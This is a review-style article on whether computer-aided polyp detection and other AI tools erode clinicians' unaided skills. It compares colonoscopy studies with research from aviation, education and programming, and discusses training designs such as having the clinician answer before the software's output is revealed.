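A fixed standard can also hide a decline. In the simplified example, an endoscopist whose ADR dropped from 40% to 30% would still beat the 25% target. Their score would keep falling, by 5 points per 100 colonoscopies instead of 15, and stay on the acceptable side of the chart. CUSUM analysis is therefore good at showing that endoscopists remain competent, but less good at showing that they are as skilled as before.

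Another difficulty is that endoscopists may improve through practice over three years, which could cancel out a loss caused by the software. The two effects cannot be separated because the hospital had no group that worked without CADe throughout. The study also took place at a single hospital, and according to the editorial, the research team included people who had developed the software.

### A dispute over missed cancers

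Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, also noticed that endoscopists in the Japanese results had found more large adenomas, more high-grade adenomas (those closest to becoming cancer) and more invasive cancers without CADe than with it. They suggest that the software may distract endoscopists by drawing their attention to trivial growths.

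In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the Japanese researchers report high-grade adenomas as 4.6% without CADe and 3.0% with it, but the counts are 79 and 72. Those counts are almost equal in two groups of 2,356 patients, so the percentages must have a different denominator, perhaps the number of growths found. The difference in cancers, 31 found without CADe and 16 with it, is harder to dismiss.

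The researchers point out that the cancers averaged about 2 cm across, a size endoscopists would be unlikely to overlook in either group. They think it more likely that the two groups of patients differed in some way the matching did not account for.

That is plausible, but it also weakens the study's main result. If the patients examined without CADe were more likely to have cancer, they may also have been more likely to have adenomas, which could have kept the unaided detection rate up while the endoscopists' skill declined. The study is reassuring about long-term use of CADe, but its evidence is as vulnerable to hidden differences between patients as the evidence from Poland.

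### What happened in Norway when the software was removed

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, report a trial in which endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics worked first without CADe, then with it, and then without it again. The trial ran from November 2021 to June 2025, and each endoscopist aimed to do at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase. Six of the 13 endoscopists were experienced, meaning they had already done more than 1,000 colonoscopies.

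The trial measured how often endoscopists found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Norway's national register uses this measure because it is available immediately, before a pathologist has checked whether a polyp is an adenoma.

| Phase | Colonoscopies by experienced endoscopists | Share with a polyp of 5 mm or more |
|---|---|---|
| Before CADe | 1,075 | 28.3% |
| With CADe | 1,088 | 26.7% |
| After CADe was removed | 1,045 | 27.2% |

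The odds of finding such a polyp were 7% lower after the software was removed than before it was introduced (95% confidence interval 24% lower to 12% higher). This is compatible with anything from a fall of about five percentage points in the detection rate to a rise of about two, including no change. The rate fell for three of the six experienced endoscopists and rose for the other three. The largest fall was from 36.1% to 28.5%, and the largest rise was from 14.3% to 27.7%, though the 27.7% comes from only 47 colonoscopies.

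These endoscopists also did not find more polyps with the software than without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some experienced endoscopists may have disliked the tool, and several found its sound signal disturbing. If they paid little attention to it, they had little opportunity to become dependent on it. The result is therefore only weak evidence about endoscopists who rely on CADe.

The fall in Poland was in adenomas that were not advanced, many of which were probably smaller than 5 mm. The trial in Norway did not count polyps that small, so a similar fall there could have gone unnoticed.

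Pedersen and colleagues offer another reason for the different results. When researchers measured the endoscopists' unaided work, those in Poland were still using the software on other days, whereas those in Norway had stopped using it. The loss of detection might therefore disappear after the software is removed. The experienced endoscopists' colonoscopies in the last phase took place on average about four months after those in the CADe phase, which might have been long enough for them to recover. The trial did not report separately on the first weeks after removal, when a temporary loss should have been largest.

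### Can the Polish and Japanese results both be right?

*Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* (2026), a review, calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent. A temporary effect that ends when the software is removed could explain why the Polish and Norwegian results differ. It would not explain why the Japanese results differ from the Polish ones, because endoscopists in Japan, like those in Poland, alternated between working with CADe and without it.

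However, the Polish study covered about the first three months after CADe was introduced, while the Japanese study covered three years. Unaided detection might dip soon after CADe arrives and then recover as endoscopists learn how far to trust it, in which case both results could be correct. Alternatively, the Polish fall may have come from a change in patients, with neither group losing any skill, or practice over three years may have concealed a loss in Japan.

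Together, the two studies suggest that experienced endoscopists may find fewer adenomas without the software soon after they start using it, but that a lasting decline is not inevitable. The Polish result gives departments good reason not to assume that unaided skill will persist without effort to maintain it, but it does not establish that CADe caused the fall or how large a fall to expect elsewhere. Neither study shows that patients developed more cancers because their endoscopists had become used to the software.

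## Why would an experienced clinician's skill fade?

If endoscopists do find fewer adenomas unaided after they start using CADe, there are at least three possible reasons. The first is disuse, since people gradually lose skills they don't practise. The second is changed attention, because an endoscopist used to green boxes may wait for one to appear instead of searching the whole picture. The third is lower effort or confidence, as someone used to help may give up sooner when working alone.

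Each explanation predicts a different pattern, so researchers could in principle tell them apart.

| Explanation | How unaided detection falls | What happens once the software is gone | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disuse | Slowly, over months or years | Detection recovers with practice | Clinicians who use the software most lose most |
| Changed attention | As soon as the expected cues are missing | Detection recovers quickly | The eyes cover less of the picture |
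| Lower effort or confidence | As soon as the help is missing | Detection recovers when motivation or confidence returns | Clinicians withdraw the camera faster and take fewer second looks |

### How fast do unused skills decay?

*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a meta-analysis, combined 1,344 results from 457 reports on skills that involve movement. The studies measured how well people performed at the end of training and again after a gap. On average, accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations for each month without use, and after about six and a half months people had lost half of what they gained in training. Speed took about 13 months to fall by half.

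At that rate, three months without any practice would lower skill by 0.24 standard deviations. Comparing this with the Polish result requires an assumption about how much endoscopists differ. Before the software was introduced, the ADRs of the four Polish centres had a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. On that scale, three months without practice would lower the ADR by about 2 points, a third of the 6-point fall in the study.

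The Polish endoscopists also kept practising without the software, doing nearly half of the colonoscopies in the later period unaided by it. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, a dissertation that reports an earlier version of the analysis, found that even occasional practice slowed the loss of accuracy. Disuse should therefore have lowered these endoscopists' performance by less than 2 points.

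This is only a rough estimate. Nearly half of the gaps studied lasted a week or less, so the figures for longer periods are less certain. Tatel also suspects that the studies understate decay, because people start to relearn a skill during the test. But endoscopists with decades of experience should forget more slowly than people who have just finished a training course.

The COVID-19 pandemic provided a natural test of how disuse affects skill, because British endoscopy activity fell to 12% of its previous level between March and June 2020. *Fall in colonoscopy completion rates is short lived after a break* (Thoufeeq, 2022) found that endoscopists completed a smaller share of colonoscopies after the interruption, but only for a short time. Completing a colonoscopy means getting the camera to the far end of the large bowel, which depends mostly on handling the instrument. Endoscopists could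 recover that skill quickly but take longer to regain their ability to spot polyps.

### What airline pilots lose first

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer than endoscopists, so researchers have had more time to study how it affects their skills. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) reports simulator tests of 16 Boeing 747 pilots. They averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, mostly in highly automated aircraft. All had learned to navigate with radio beacons, but none still practised it.

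The researchers first had the pilots steer by hand along a route that the flight computer still displayed. In another part of the test, they had to navigate without that computer. The table shows how often the pilots made an error large enough to matter in a real flight.

| Task | Share of attempts with a significant error |
|---|---|
| Steering by hand: stay on course during the arrival | 2% |
| Steering by hand: keep to the assigned altitude during the arrival | 10% |
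| Steering by hand: keep to the assigned speed during the arrival | 15% |
| Navigating: set the course for the final approach | 25% |
| Navigating: fly the right heading after abandoning the landing | 38% |
| Navigating: identify the point at which to abandon the landing | 44% |

Only one of the 16 pilots completed the navigation test without a significant error. The researchers also made instruments fail after secretly turning off the warnings. When the altimeter failed, all 16 pilots said that something was wrong, but only 11 checked it against another altimeter, and 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude.

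Pilots' thinking skills therefore seem to fade before their manual control does. But Casner and colleagues had no earlier measurements of the same pilots, so they could not show that anyone had declined. They describe an older experiment that did have such measurements. Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots until they were proficient, stopped them flying for four months and then tested them again. The pilots' manual control held up well, but they had become significantly worse at remembering procedures and keeping track of the flight.

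Manual skills can fade too. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew a simulated approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, flew less precisely than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted precision better than total experience did, which suggests that a long career does not protect a skill the pilot rarely uses.

It is unclear which of these skills is most like searching for polyps. If spotting a flat growth takes deliberate thought, as navigation does, endoscopists might lose the skill fairly quickly. But an experienced endoscopist may search the picture as automatically as a pilot scans the instruments, and Casner's pilots kept most of their scanning skill.

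### Do endoscopists wait for the box?

In *The influence of computer-aided polyp detection systems on reaction time*, Troya, Fitting and colleagues (2022) used eye tracking to look for changes in attention. Eleven experienced participants and ten novices watched 29 short colonoscopy videos twice, at least three weeks apart, once with the boxes drawn by GI Genius and once without. Seventeen of the videos contained a polyp. In the other 12, the software marked only harmless spots. Participants pressed a button when they saw a polyp.

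Participants' eyes travelled a median of 233 cm per video with the software's boxes on, compared with 249 cm without them. The difference was greater in videos without polyps, where the median was 330 cm with the boxes on and 369 cm without them. Troya and colleagues suggest that participants kept their gaze more focused because they were waiting for a box to appear, and warn that this could cause an endoscopist to miss a polyp that the software does not mark.

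In this experiment, however, the narrower search did not lead to more misses. Participants found a median of 16 of the 17 polyps both with and without the software. They were also no faster with the boxes, although the software usually marked a polyp almost two seconds before they reacted. The clearest harm was that they mistook normal tissue for a polyp more often, in a median of six videos with the software compared with four without it.

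Two Israeli gastroenterologists cited the eye-tracking results in their published exchange with Budzyń and colleagues, arguing that endoscopists who use the software look for its marks instead of polyps. But Troya and colleagues measured gaze while the software was on. The narrower search could explain a fall in unaided detection only if it continued after the software was switched off, which the experiment did not test. The participants also watched recorded videos, so they could not move the camera for a better view.

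There is better evidence that changing where endoscopists look can greatly affect detection. The American Gastroenterological Association's *Peripheral gaze guidance improves adenoma detection rate* describes EYE-SIGHT, a Japanese trial in which 18 endoscopists examined 400 patients. In half of the colonoscopies, an eye tracker played a high tone when the endoscopist looked towards the edges of the screen and a low warning tone otherwise. The adenoma detection rate was 53.3% with this guidance and 39.2% without it, though the endoscopists spent about the same time looking.

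That 14-point gain is more than twice the size of the Polish fall. As in Poland, detection of advanced adenomas did not change. The endoscopists knew when they were receiving guidance, so they may also have searched harder in general. Even so, the trial makes it plausible that an endoscopist could miss many more small adenomas by looking in the wrong places, without losing any ability to recognise them.

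### Do people try less hard after getting help?

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) report three randomised experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. In each, half the participants worked on a set of problems with GPT-5 available in a sidebar, and the rest worked alone. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone the same three problems. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

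| Experiment | People analysed | Problems solved after using AI | Problems solved without ever having AI | Problems skipped after using AI | Problems skipped without ever having AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeated | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first result probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people with AI could pass by copying its answers. As a result, they excluded 43 people from the group without AI and only 6 from the group with it, which left more weak participants in the AI group. In the second experiment they used a test taken before the AI was available, and the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically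 significant.

Skipping would account for only about half of the gap in each experiment, even if participants would have solved every extra problem they skipped. The rest came from wrong answers. The participants who had used AI may have been careless, but they had also had less practice at solving such problems themselves.

How people used the AI seemed to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of those with AI said they had mainly asked it for answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems when working without it. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who had never had AI. But participants chose how to use the AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

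Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people might persist less. Quick answers may change their sense of how long a task should take, so working alone feels harder. They also get fewer chances to find out what they can do by themselves, which may leave them less confident.

The conditions of this experiment were very different from those in a clinic. The participants used AI for 10 to 15 minutes, faced no consequences for giving up and took the final test immediately, so the effect may have faded within hours. CADe also leaves more of the work to its user than a chatbot that supplies the answer. An endoscopist cannot skip a patient but could make less effort by withdrawing the camera a little faster or not looking behind a fold again. Budzyń's group suggested something similar about their own results. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, quotes their view that continuous exposure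 can make clinicians "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they decide without AI.

### Which explanation fits a fall within three months?

If the software caused the fall in the Polish study, changed attention and lower effort explain its timing better than disuse. Both can take effect almost immediately, whereas a well-practised skill should fade slowly, especially when the clinician still uses it every week. They would also fit the lack of a clear decline in Norway after the software was removed. But this evidence is indirect, because none of the colonoscopy studies tracked endoscopists' eyes before and after they began to use CADe, and the Polish study did not record how long they spent looking.

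Whether "deskilling" is the right word depends on the cause. An endoscopist who searches less widely because she expects the software to draw a box around any polyp still has the skill and could use it if reminded. A missed polyp is just as bad for the patient either way, but a reminder might solve this problem, whereas a loss of skill would require practice.

The cause also affects how skill is likely to change over time. A habit of waiting for cues might lower unaided detection by a fixed amount, whereas disuse should do more damage each year, particularly if endoscopists use the software for every patient. Lenharo describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade. When they lost it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. A three-month study of endoscopists who alternate between working with and without the software cannot show whether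 such a loss occurs.

Researchers could learn more by measuring unaided detection every week. A sudden drop that levelled off would suggest a change in attention or effort, while a continuing decline would suggest disuse. Eye tracking and withdrawal times could then help to distinguish attention from effort. An endoscopist who takes as long as before but looks at less of the screen has probably changed how she searches, while one who finishes sooner may be trying less hard.

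### Why clinicians may not notice

*Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* (Macnamara, Berber and colleagues, 2024) argues that experts may lose skill without realising it. A surgeon who operates every week with AI assistance may become worse at the parts the AI handles, such as navigating complicated anatomy. She has no obvious reason to suspect this, because she is still doing the job and her patients do well, whereas a surgeon who has not operated for a year knows that she is out of practice.

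An invented example shows how good overall results could hide a decline in an endoscopist's unaided skill. Suppose she has an ADR of 37% before CADe arrives. She then uses it for half of her patients and finds adenomas in 45% of them, while her unaided rate drops to 33%. Her overall ADR is now 39%, so her annual report shows an improvement. She is also unlikely to notice the decline during her work, because she usually gets no sign that she has missed a polyp.

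Macnamara and colleagues also expect AI to erode skill faster than older kinds of automation did. They reason that AI takes over more of the thinking, and that mental skills fade faster than physical ones. Their article is a theoretical argument, and when they wrote it they knew of no research on how AI assistants affect users' skill. The pilot studies support the claim that mental skills fade faster, but Tatel found that people retained complex tasks better than simple ones. Tatel's analysis covered only skills that involve movement, so it may not apply to reading a scan or making a diagnosis.

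Lenharo cites a survey of American health workers in which 77% of physicians were concerned about losing skills. But a clinician can worry about the risk in general without noticing a change in their own work, and Macnamara and colleagues say experts' awareness of their own decline still needs research.

### Has the skill gone, or has attention moved?

In response to Budzyń and colleagues, Van de Sande and colleagues proposed a more favourable explanation, skill reallocation. Endoscopists might use the attention they save to expose more of the bowel, tell important growths from trivial ones and decide what to do next. Their unaided detection could then fall even though they had become better at other parts of the job.

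Research in aviation suggests that people do not always put the attention that automation saves them back into the task. Cockpit automation is meant partly to free pilots to follow the progress of the flight. Yet when Casner and colleagues asked pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about, it was something unrelated to the flight 20% of the time with the autopilot on and 7% of the time when they flew by hand without guidance. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors. This doesn't prove that mind-wandering had weakened their skills.

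The VA study gives little support to reallocation either. If endoscopists there had used the attention CADe freed to expose more of the bowel, they might have found more sessile serrated lesions, but the study found no significant increase. This evidence is indirect, because exposing more of the bowel does not make a flat lesion easier to recognise.

A more direct test would be to record unaided colonoscopies before endoscopists start using CADe and again several months later. Researchers could then run the software on the recordings and have experts check what it marks. This would separate polyps that were visible but overlooked from stretches of bowel that the camera never showed. Endoscopists would overlook more visible polyps than before whether their attention had moved or they had only lost skill, but they would expose more of the bowel only if their attention had moved.

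Researchers could also ask the same endoscopists to concentrate on finding polyps for a few unaided sessions. A quick return to their old detection rate would suggest that they had kept the skill but were using their attention differently. If the rate stayed low despite a careful search, a real loss of skill would be more likely. The shift in attention could still erode the skill over several years, because endoscopists who leave most of the spotting to the software get less practice at it.

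## What happens to clinicians who learn with the software on?

Endoscopists who trained before CADe learned to find polyps unaided. That skill can fade, and practice may restore it. Trainees who have always worked with the software may never have built it. But trainees might also learn faster from software that points out the polyps they overlook than from a busy supervisor. The outcome probably depends on how much of the task they still do themselves.

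### How doctors learn to diagnose

Doctors learn to diagnose mainly by practising on real cases and getting feedback. *Quality of Narrative Feedback Generated by a Large Language Model* describes an ideal form of this, called deliberate practice, in which learners work repeatedly on activities with specific goals, measure their performance and get prompt feedback. For a trainee radiologist, the cycle might look like this:

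1. She searches a chest X-ray for anything abnormal.
2. She commits to an answer by writing that the lungs are clear.
3. A senior radiologist shows her a small nodule behind the collarbone.
4. She works out why she missed it and looks there on the next X-ray.

The second step matters because a nodule looks obvious once someone has pointed to it. She can't tell whether she would have found it herself unless she has already committed to an answer.

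Ordinary training often falls short of this ideal. *Redesigning residency training with artificial intelligence*, a paper on cancer radiotherapy, notes that trainees' experience depends on the cases they happen to see, and that feedback and exposure to uncommon problems can be inconsistent.

Software can strengthen the cycle or break it, depending on when its output appears. If it marks the nodule as soon as the X-ray opens, the trainee only has to decide whether the mark is right. If the mark appears after she has written her report, she gets feedback within seconds on every X-ray, not only those her supervisor has time to discuss. Some clinicians interviewed for *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications* feared that junior doctors would stop practising ECG interpretation if software read the tracings, while others thought that tracings highlighted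 by the software could help to teach it.

### Never-skilling, mis-skilling and false proficiency

In *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use*, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin (2025) explain the risks of never-skilling and mis-skilling to teachers. They accept that AI in training can improve simulations, give timely feedback and take over routine chores, which leaves learners more attention for harder thinking. But they worry that learners will hand over the hard thinking too. They cite a study in which more than a third of advanced medical students missed a language model's wrong answers to clinical scenarios.

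A 2026 perspective in *Nature Medicine* by Nan Liu's team at Duke-NUS Medical School in Singapore concentrates on never-skilling. Cottingham (2026), in *Charting a Course for AI in Medical Education*, summarises three ways in which the team thinks it happens:

- AI supplies the answers, so students never develop the reasoning.
- Students don't learn when to trust the output and when to check it.
- Students become unable to step back, monitor their own reasoning and recognise uncertainty.

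According to the perspective, the result may be "false proficiency". OnlineMedEd, a medical education company, explains this as competence that seems real until the AI is gone. Suppose a trainee endoscopist reaches an ADR of 45% with CADe on, and her supervisors approve her for independent work. Her unaided rate might be 40% or 20%, and nobody will know until she works in a hospital without the software.

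Greengrass argues that mis-skilling can occur at any career stage, and that even a very experienced clinician may know little about a particular kind of case.

Both journal articles make arguments about what happens to trainees but do not measure it. Cottingham reports that few data exist and that the results seem to conflict. Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* that people who do worse after losing a useful tool have not necessarily lost any ability. A fair test of never-skilling therefore compares the unaided work of trainees who learned with the tool with that of similar trainees who learned without it.

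### Trainees tested with the software on

*Upskilling or deskilling?* (Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues, 2025), a frequently cited study of radiology residents, did not make that comparison. Eight residents in Italy scored the severity of COVID-19 pneumonia on chest X-rays from 0 to 18. Each scored 50 X-rays without AI, 50 with AI available at the click of a button, and 50 with the AI's scores on screen from the start. The residents made smaller errors with AI, and their agreement with each other rose from 0.67 without it to 0.81 when its scores were always visible, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement.

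In *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling*, Oettl, Pruneski and colleagues (2026) treat this as evidence that AI can improve trainees' skills. But the residents did not take a later test without AI, so the study measured how much the software helped them, not what they had learned. They may have agreed with each other more often just because they had all seen the same suggestions.

When the AI's error was between 2 and 3 points, the residents' errors grew about as fast as the AI's. Beyond 3 points, their errors no longer grew as fast. Residents therefore seemed to resist the AI's large errors better than its moderate ones, but this too is evidence about automation bias rather than unaided skill.

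An earlier randomised trial, ENDOAID-TRAIN, has the same limitation. It tested CADe with endoscopists in training, who found adenomas in more patients when the software was on. This shows that CADe helped them during the procedure, but not that it made them better at finding adenomas without the software.

### Trainees tested with the software off

Alkattan, Alreshaid and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted training for proximal caries diagnosis by undergraduate dental students*, did test learners without the software. They randomly assigned 82 Saudi dental students to one of two versions of a one-hour class on judging the depth of tooth decay from X-rays. The same teacher used the same 20 X-rays for both groups. One group saw each X-ray beside a copy with coloured marks from AI software. The other saw only the ordinary X-rays. A day later, 79 of the students took a test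 without AI.

Students who had learned with AI judged an average of 27.7 out of 60 tooth surfaces correctly, compared with 27.4 for the others. Learning with AI therefore did no visible harm. However, both groups scored slightly lower than they had before the one-hour lesson, perhaps because they had already completed their basic radiology courses. With so little learning in either group, the comparison provides little evidence about which method teaches better, and the result is compatible with a difference of about five points in either direction.

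Alkattan and colleagues also report that the AI group finished the test faster after the lesson (12.8 minutes compared with 15.8), but that group had also been faster before it (17.2 minutes compared with 19.8). The AI group improved by 4.4 minutes and the other group by 4.0, so the result is little evidence that AI caused the difference.

Other trials suggest that AI may help beginners more. Alkattan and colleagues cite one in which students with no previous training in dental radiology detected decay more accurately if they had learned with AI, and another in which students with clinical experience did not benefit. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education* describes a similar contrast between two trials with medical students. Students who trained with AI on 100 X-rays became better at identifying hip fractures, especially if they had started with low scores. A trial that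 used only 15 chest X-rays found no significant benefit, but its software was also less accurate and had the harder task of detecting several kinds of abnormality.

The most direct evidence of mis-skilling comes from an experiment by Vicente and colleagues (2025), described by Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues. Medical trainees received advice from an AI system that made a systematic error, and they repeated the error when they later made decisions without the system. They were also slightly more accurate on the kinds of cases the AI had got right, so they had apparently learned from both its correct advice and its mistakes. This goes beyond automation bias, because the trainees no longer had the wrong advice in front of them. An experiment of this kind cannot show how often clinicians learn such errors from ordinary clinical software.

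In a later study, Cabitza and Vicente (2026) found that learners' unaided accuracy depended on how the AI support was organised, particularly on whether they got feedback after each case. Some cases followed a hidden diagnostic rule, and Cabitza and Vicente interpret the difference on those cases as a transfer of knowledge. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues are more cautious because learners might only have become more inclined to give a certain diagnosis, which would raise their scores on those cases even if they were no better at telling one condition from another.

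### An experiment with programmers

A trial outside medicine shows in more detail how people can finish a task with AI and learn less from it. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 people who programmed regularly, most of them professional or freelance software developers. None had used Trio, a collection of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it. Half could use an AI assistant, based on GPT-4o, that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

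The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Participants without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them how. The AI group was not significantly faster on average, partly because some people spent a long time writing questions for the assistant.

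Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| How participants used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time on the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
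| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Relied on it to find errors or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, close to the score of the group without AI, so asking for explanations seems mostly to have preserved learning rather than increased it. But participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked for explanations may have been more motivated or more able from the start. Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in their fractions experiment, where participants also chose how to use the AI.

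The general lesson probably applies to medicine, where a trainee can also accept a finished answer without doing the reasoning. It applies best to chatbots that propose a diagnosis or write a treatment plan, and less well to CADe, which leaves more of the work to the trainee.

The size of the effect is harder to generalize to doctors. Shen and Tamkin's participants were told to finish as fast as possible, spent at most 35 minutes on the tasks and took the quiz straight afterwards, whereas doctors train for years. Programmers also get feedback from their code, because a faulty program often stops or gives an error message. A trainee endoscopist who overlooks a polyp usually gets no such signal. Working without AI may therefore teach her less than it taught the programmers, unless a supervisor or a later reading of the recording tells her what she missed.

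### Can AI act as a tutor?

Supporters of AI in training argue that it can supply the missing feedback. Oettl and colleagues suggest that clinicians learn a little from each AI suggestion because they have to review it and then confirm or override it. They also compare AI to the calculator, which they say freed mathematicians for more advanced problems. But a calculator is almost never wrong, whereas doctors have to notice when medical software is, and that takes the very skill that trainees who rely on it may not develop. Oettl and colleagues themselves consider never-skilling a greater long-term threat to medical education than deskilling.

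Small trials in radiology give the tutoring idea some support. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* describes one in which 12 residents learned to classify breast ultrasound images. Residents who learned with computer-aided diagnosis scored 52 on average, compared with 54 for those taught by an expert and 38 for those who studied alone. With so few residents, one or two unusually good learners could have changed the averages considerably.

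A larger trial suggests that AI works better alongside a teacher. *ChatGPT-4o with faculty guidance outperforms AI-only and traditional learning in ultrasonography training* reports on 45 first-year residents in China, who studied for an hour a day. One group used textbooks and approved websites, another used only ChatGPT, and a third used ChatGPT and met a senior doctor once a week to evaluate and correct its answers. The third group did best. The weekly meeting replaced an hour of private study, so these residents did not spend longer learning. A teacher who corrects the AI's answers also gives some protection against mis-skilling.

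Larger trials in schools and universities show how much the tool's design matters. In an experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025), about 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics with or without GPT-4. According to *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), students with unrestricted access did 48% better during practice but 17% worse in a later exam without it. A version that guided students instead of simply giving answers largely avoided this harm. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues caution that the fall in exam scores is less certain under a stricter statistical analysis. They also note that students with the guided version did much better in practice but showed no detectable gain in the exam. A teacher who saw only their practice scores would have overestimated what they could do alone.

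Contractor and Reyes compared learning sessions with and without AI in an experiment with 211 students, reported in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026). Students who had used AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test without it, and a smaller advantage remained a week later. They were also more likely to break the rules during the first test, which may have inflated that result. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that the gains were concentrated among students who had asked the AI to explain concepts. Students who had used it to produce text lost their advantage when they worked without the AI.

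*Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) describes two further trials of AI tutors. In one, the tutor made students complete the reasoning steps themselves, and they learned more in less time than classmates taught with active-learning methods. In the other, which lasted two years, a tutor that coached students produced only small gains, no larger than those from ordinary practice software. A well-designed tutor helps only if students use it as intended.

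Evidence from longer use outside experiments is more concerning. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites an analysis of 26,811 Chinese secondary students over 30 months. After they began using AI, their homework scores rose but their closed-book exam scores fell. The students were not randomly assigned to use AI, so other differences may have contributed. Still, a medical school that judged its students only on work done with AI could overlook a similar decline.

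### When should trainees get the software?

Teachers have proposed several ways to keep the benefits of AI without depriving trainees of practice. The proposals differ mainly in whether they restrict the software for a period of training, for part of each case, or until the trainee passes a test.

| Design | What the trainee does | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided first | Learns the task for a set period before using the software | Builds a skill that does not depend on the tool | Delays the software's feedback |
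| Answer then reveal | Commits to an answer on each case, then sees the software's output | Combines practice with immediate feedback | The software may teach its own errors |
| Graded access | Gets the software for a task after showing competence without it | Adjusts to the individual | Needs reliable tests of unaided skill |

Having trainees start without AI is the simplest design to explain, but it is hard to enforce. Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Teammate*, cite a survey in which 85.5% of medical trainees already used AI tools for clinical decisions, academic writing or research, and 97.1% had received no formal teaching about AI. Educators also disagree about whether students should wait to use AI. Cottingham describes a medical college in Cincinnati where students use AI exercises from their first year. Laurah Turner, who leads the college's work on AI in education,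 argues that AI can build skill if it requires mental effort from the student.

If a hospital uses CADe for every patient, switching it off for a trainee might mean missing adenomas that the software would have marked. Recorded procedures and simulators avoid this problem, although they give less practice in handling the camera. A supervisor could also watch the software's marks on a separate screen during a live procedure and reveal them only after the trainee has inspected that part of the bowel.

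Answer-then-reveal fits the learning cycle most closely, because the trainee searches and commits to an answer before getting feedback. The residents in Savardi's study also said they would prefer to see the AI's scores after forming their own opinion. But a trainee may treat the software's output as the correct answer when it is only another opinion. For practice, teachers can use old cases in which a biopsy or follow-up has established the diagnosis, and show the trainee both the software's answer and the true one, so that she can learn from the software's errors as well as her own.

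Abdulnour and colleagues propose a structured conversation for live cases, called DEFT-AI. According to Ochsner's *Teaching Medicine in the Age of AI*, the supervisor first asks the trainee about her own reasoning and what she asked the AI. They then discuss the evidence for and against the diagnosis, and where her reasoning differed from the AI's answer. This takes more of the supervisor's time than approving a correct answer, but it can reveal that the trainee does not understand why the answer is correct.

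Graded access allows for trainees who progress at different speeds and may be good at one task but not another. Liu's team proposes that students first demonstrate independent reasoning, then practise finding and correcting AI's errors, and only later learn to work with it as a partner. *Flight rules for clinical AI* similarly suggests restricting trainees' use of AI tools in clinical care until they have basic competence, and continuing to monitor their skills afterwards.

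Tsim and colleagues would decide task by task whether a trainee should use AI. In their example, a second-year medical student on her first day in an emergency department should work out the possible causes of a patient's chest pain without AI, with help from a doctor. A senior resident who has seen hundreds of such patients could use AI for the same task. No one has yet tested their framework empirically.

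Trainees probably cannot judge when they are ready to use the software. Tsim and colleagues cite a study of 157 first-year medical students working with virtual patients, in which at least 95% overestimated their own performance. Good results with the software on are also an unreliable guide, because they may reflect false proficiency. A department that wants to base access to the software on competence therefore has to test each trainee with the software off, on cases with known answers.

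## In what order should clinician, software and checklist work?

The timing of the software's output matters for experienced clinicians as well as for trainees. A radiologist who sees a mark before looking at the X-ray may check the marked spot and little else. If the mark appears after she has written down her own reading, it may show her something she missed, but she may be reluctant to change her mind. The table sets out five common arrangements.

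| Arrangement | Steps | Unaided practice for the clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Software first | The software gives its answer, then the clinician studies the case and accepts or changes it | Little, because the clinician mostly judges an existing answer |
| Software alongside | Marks appear while the clinician is searching | Some, but always with cues present |
| Clinician first | The clinician records a judgement, sees the software's output, then keeps or changes the judgement | A full reading of every case |
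| Alert on disagreement | The clinician records a judgement and sees the software's output only if it suggests an error | A full reading of every case |
| Software clears some cases | The software clears the cases it rates as safest and clinicians read the rest | Fewer cases, with a higher share of difficult ones |

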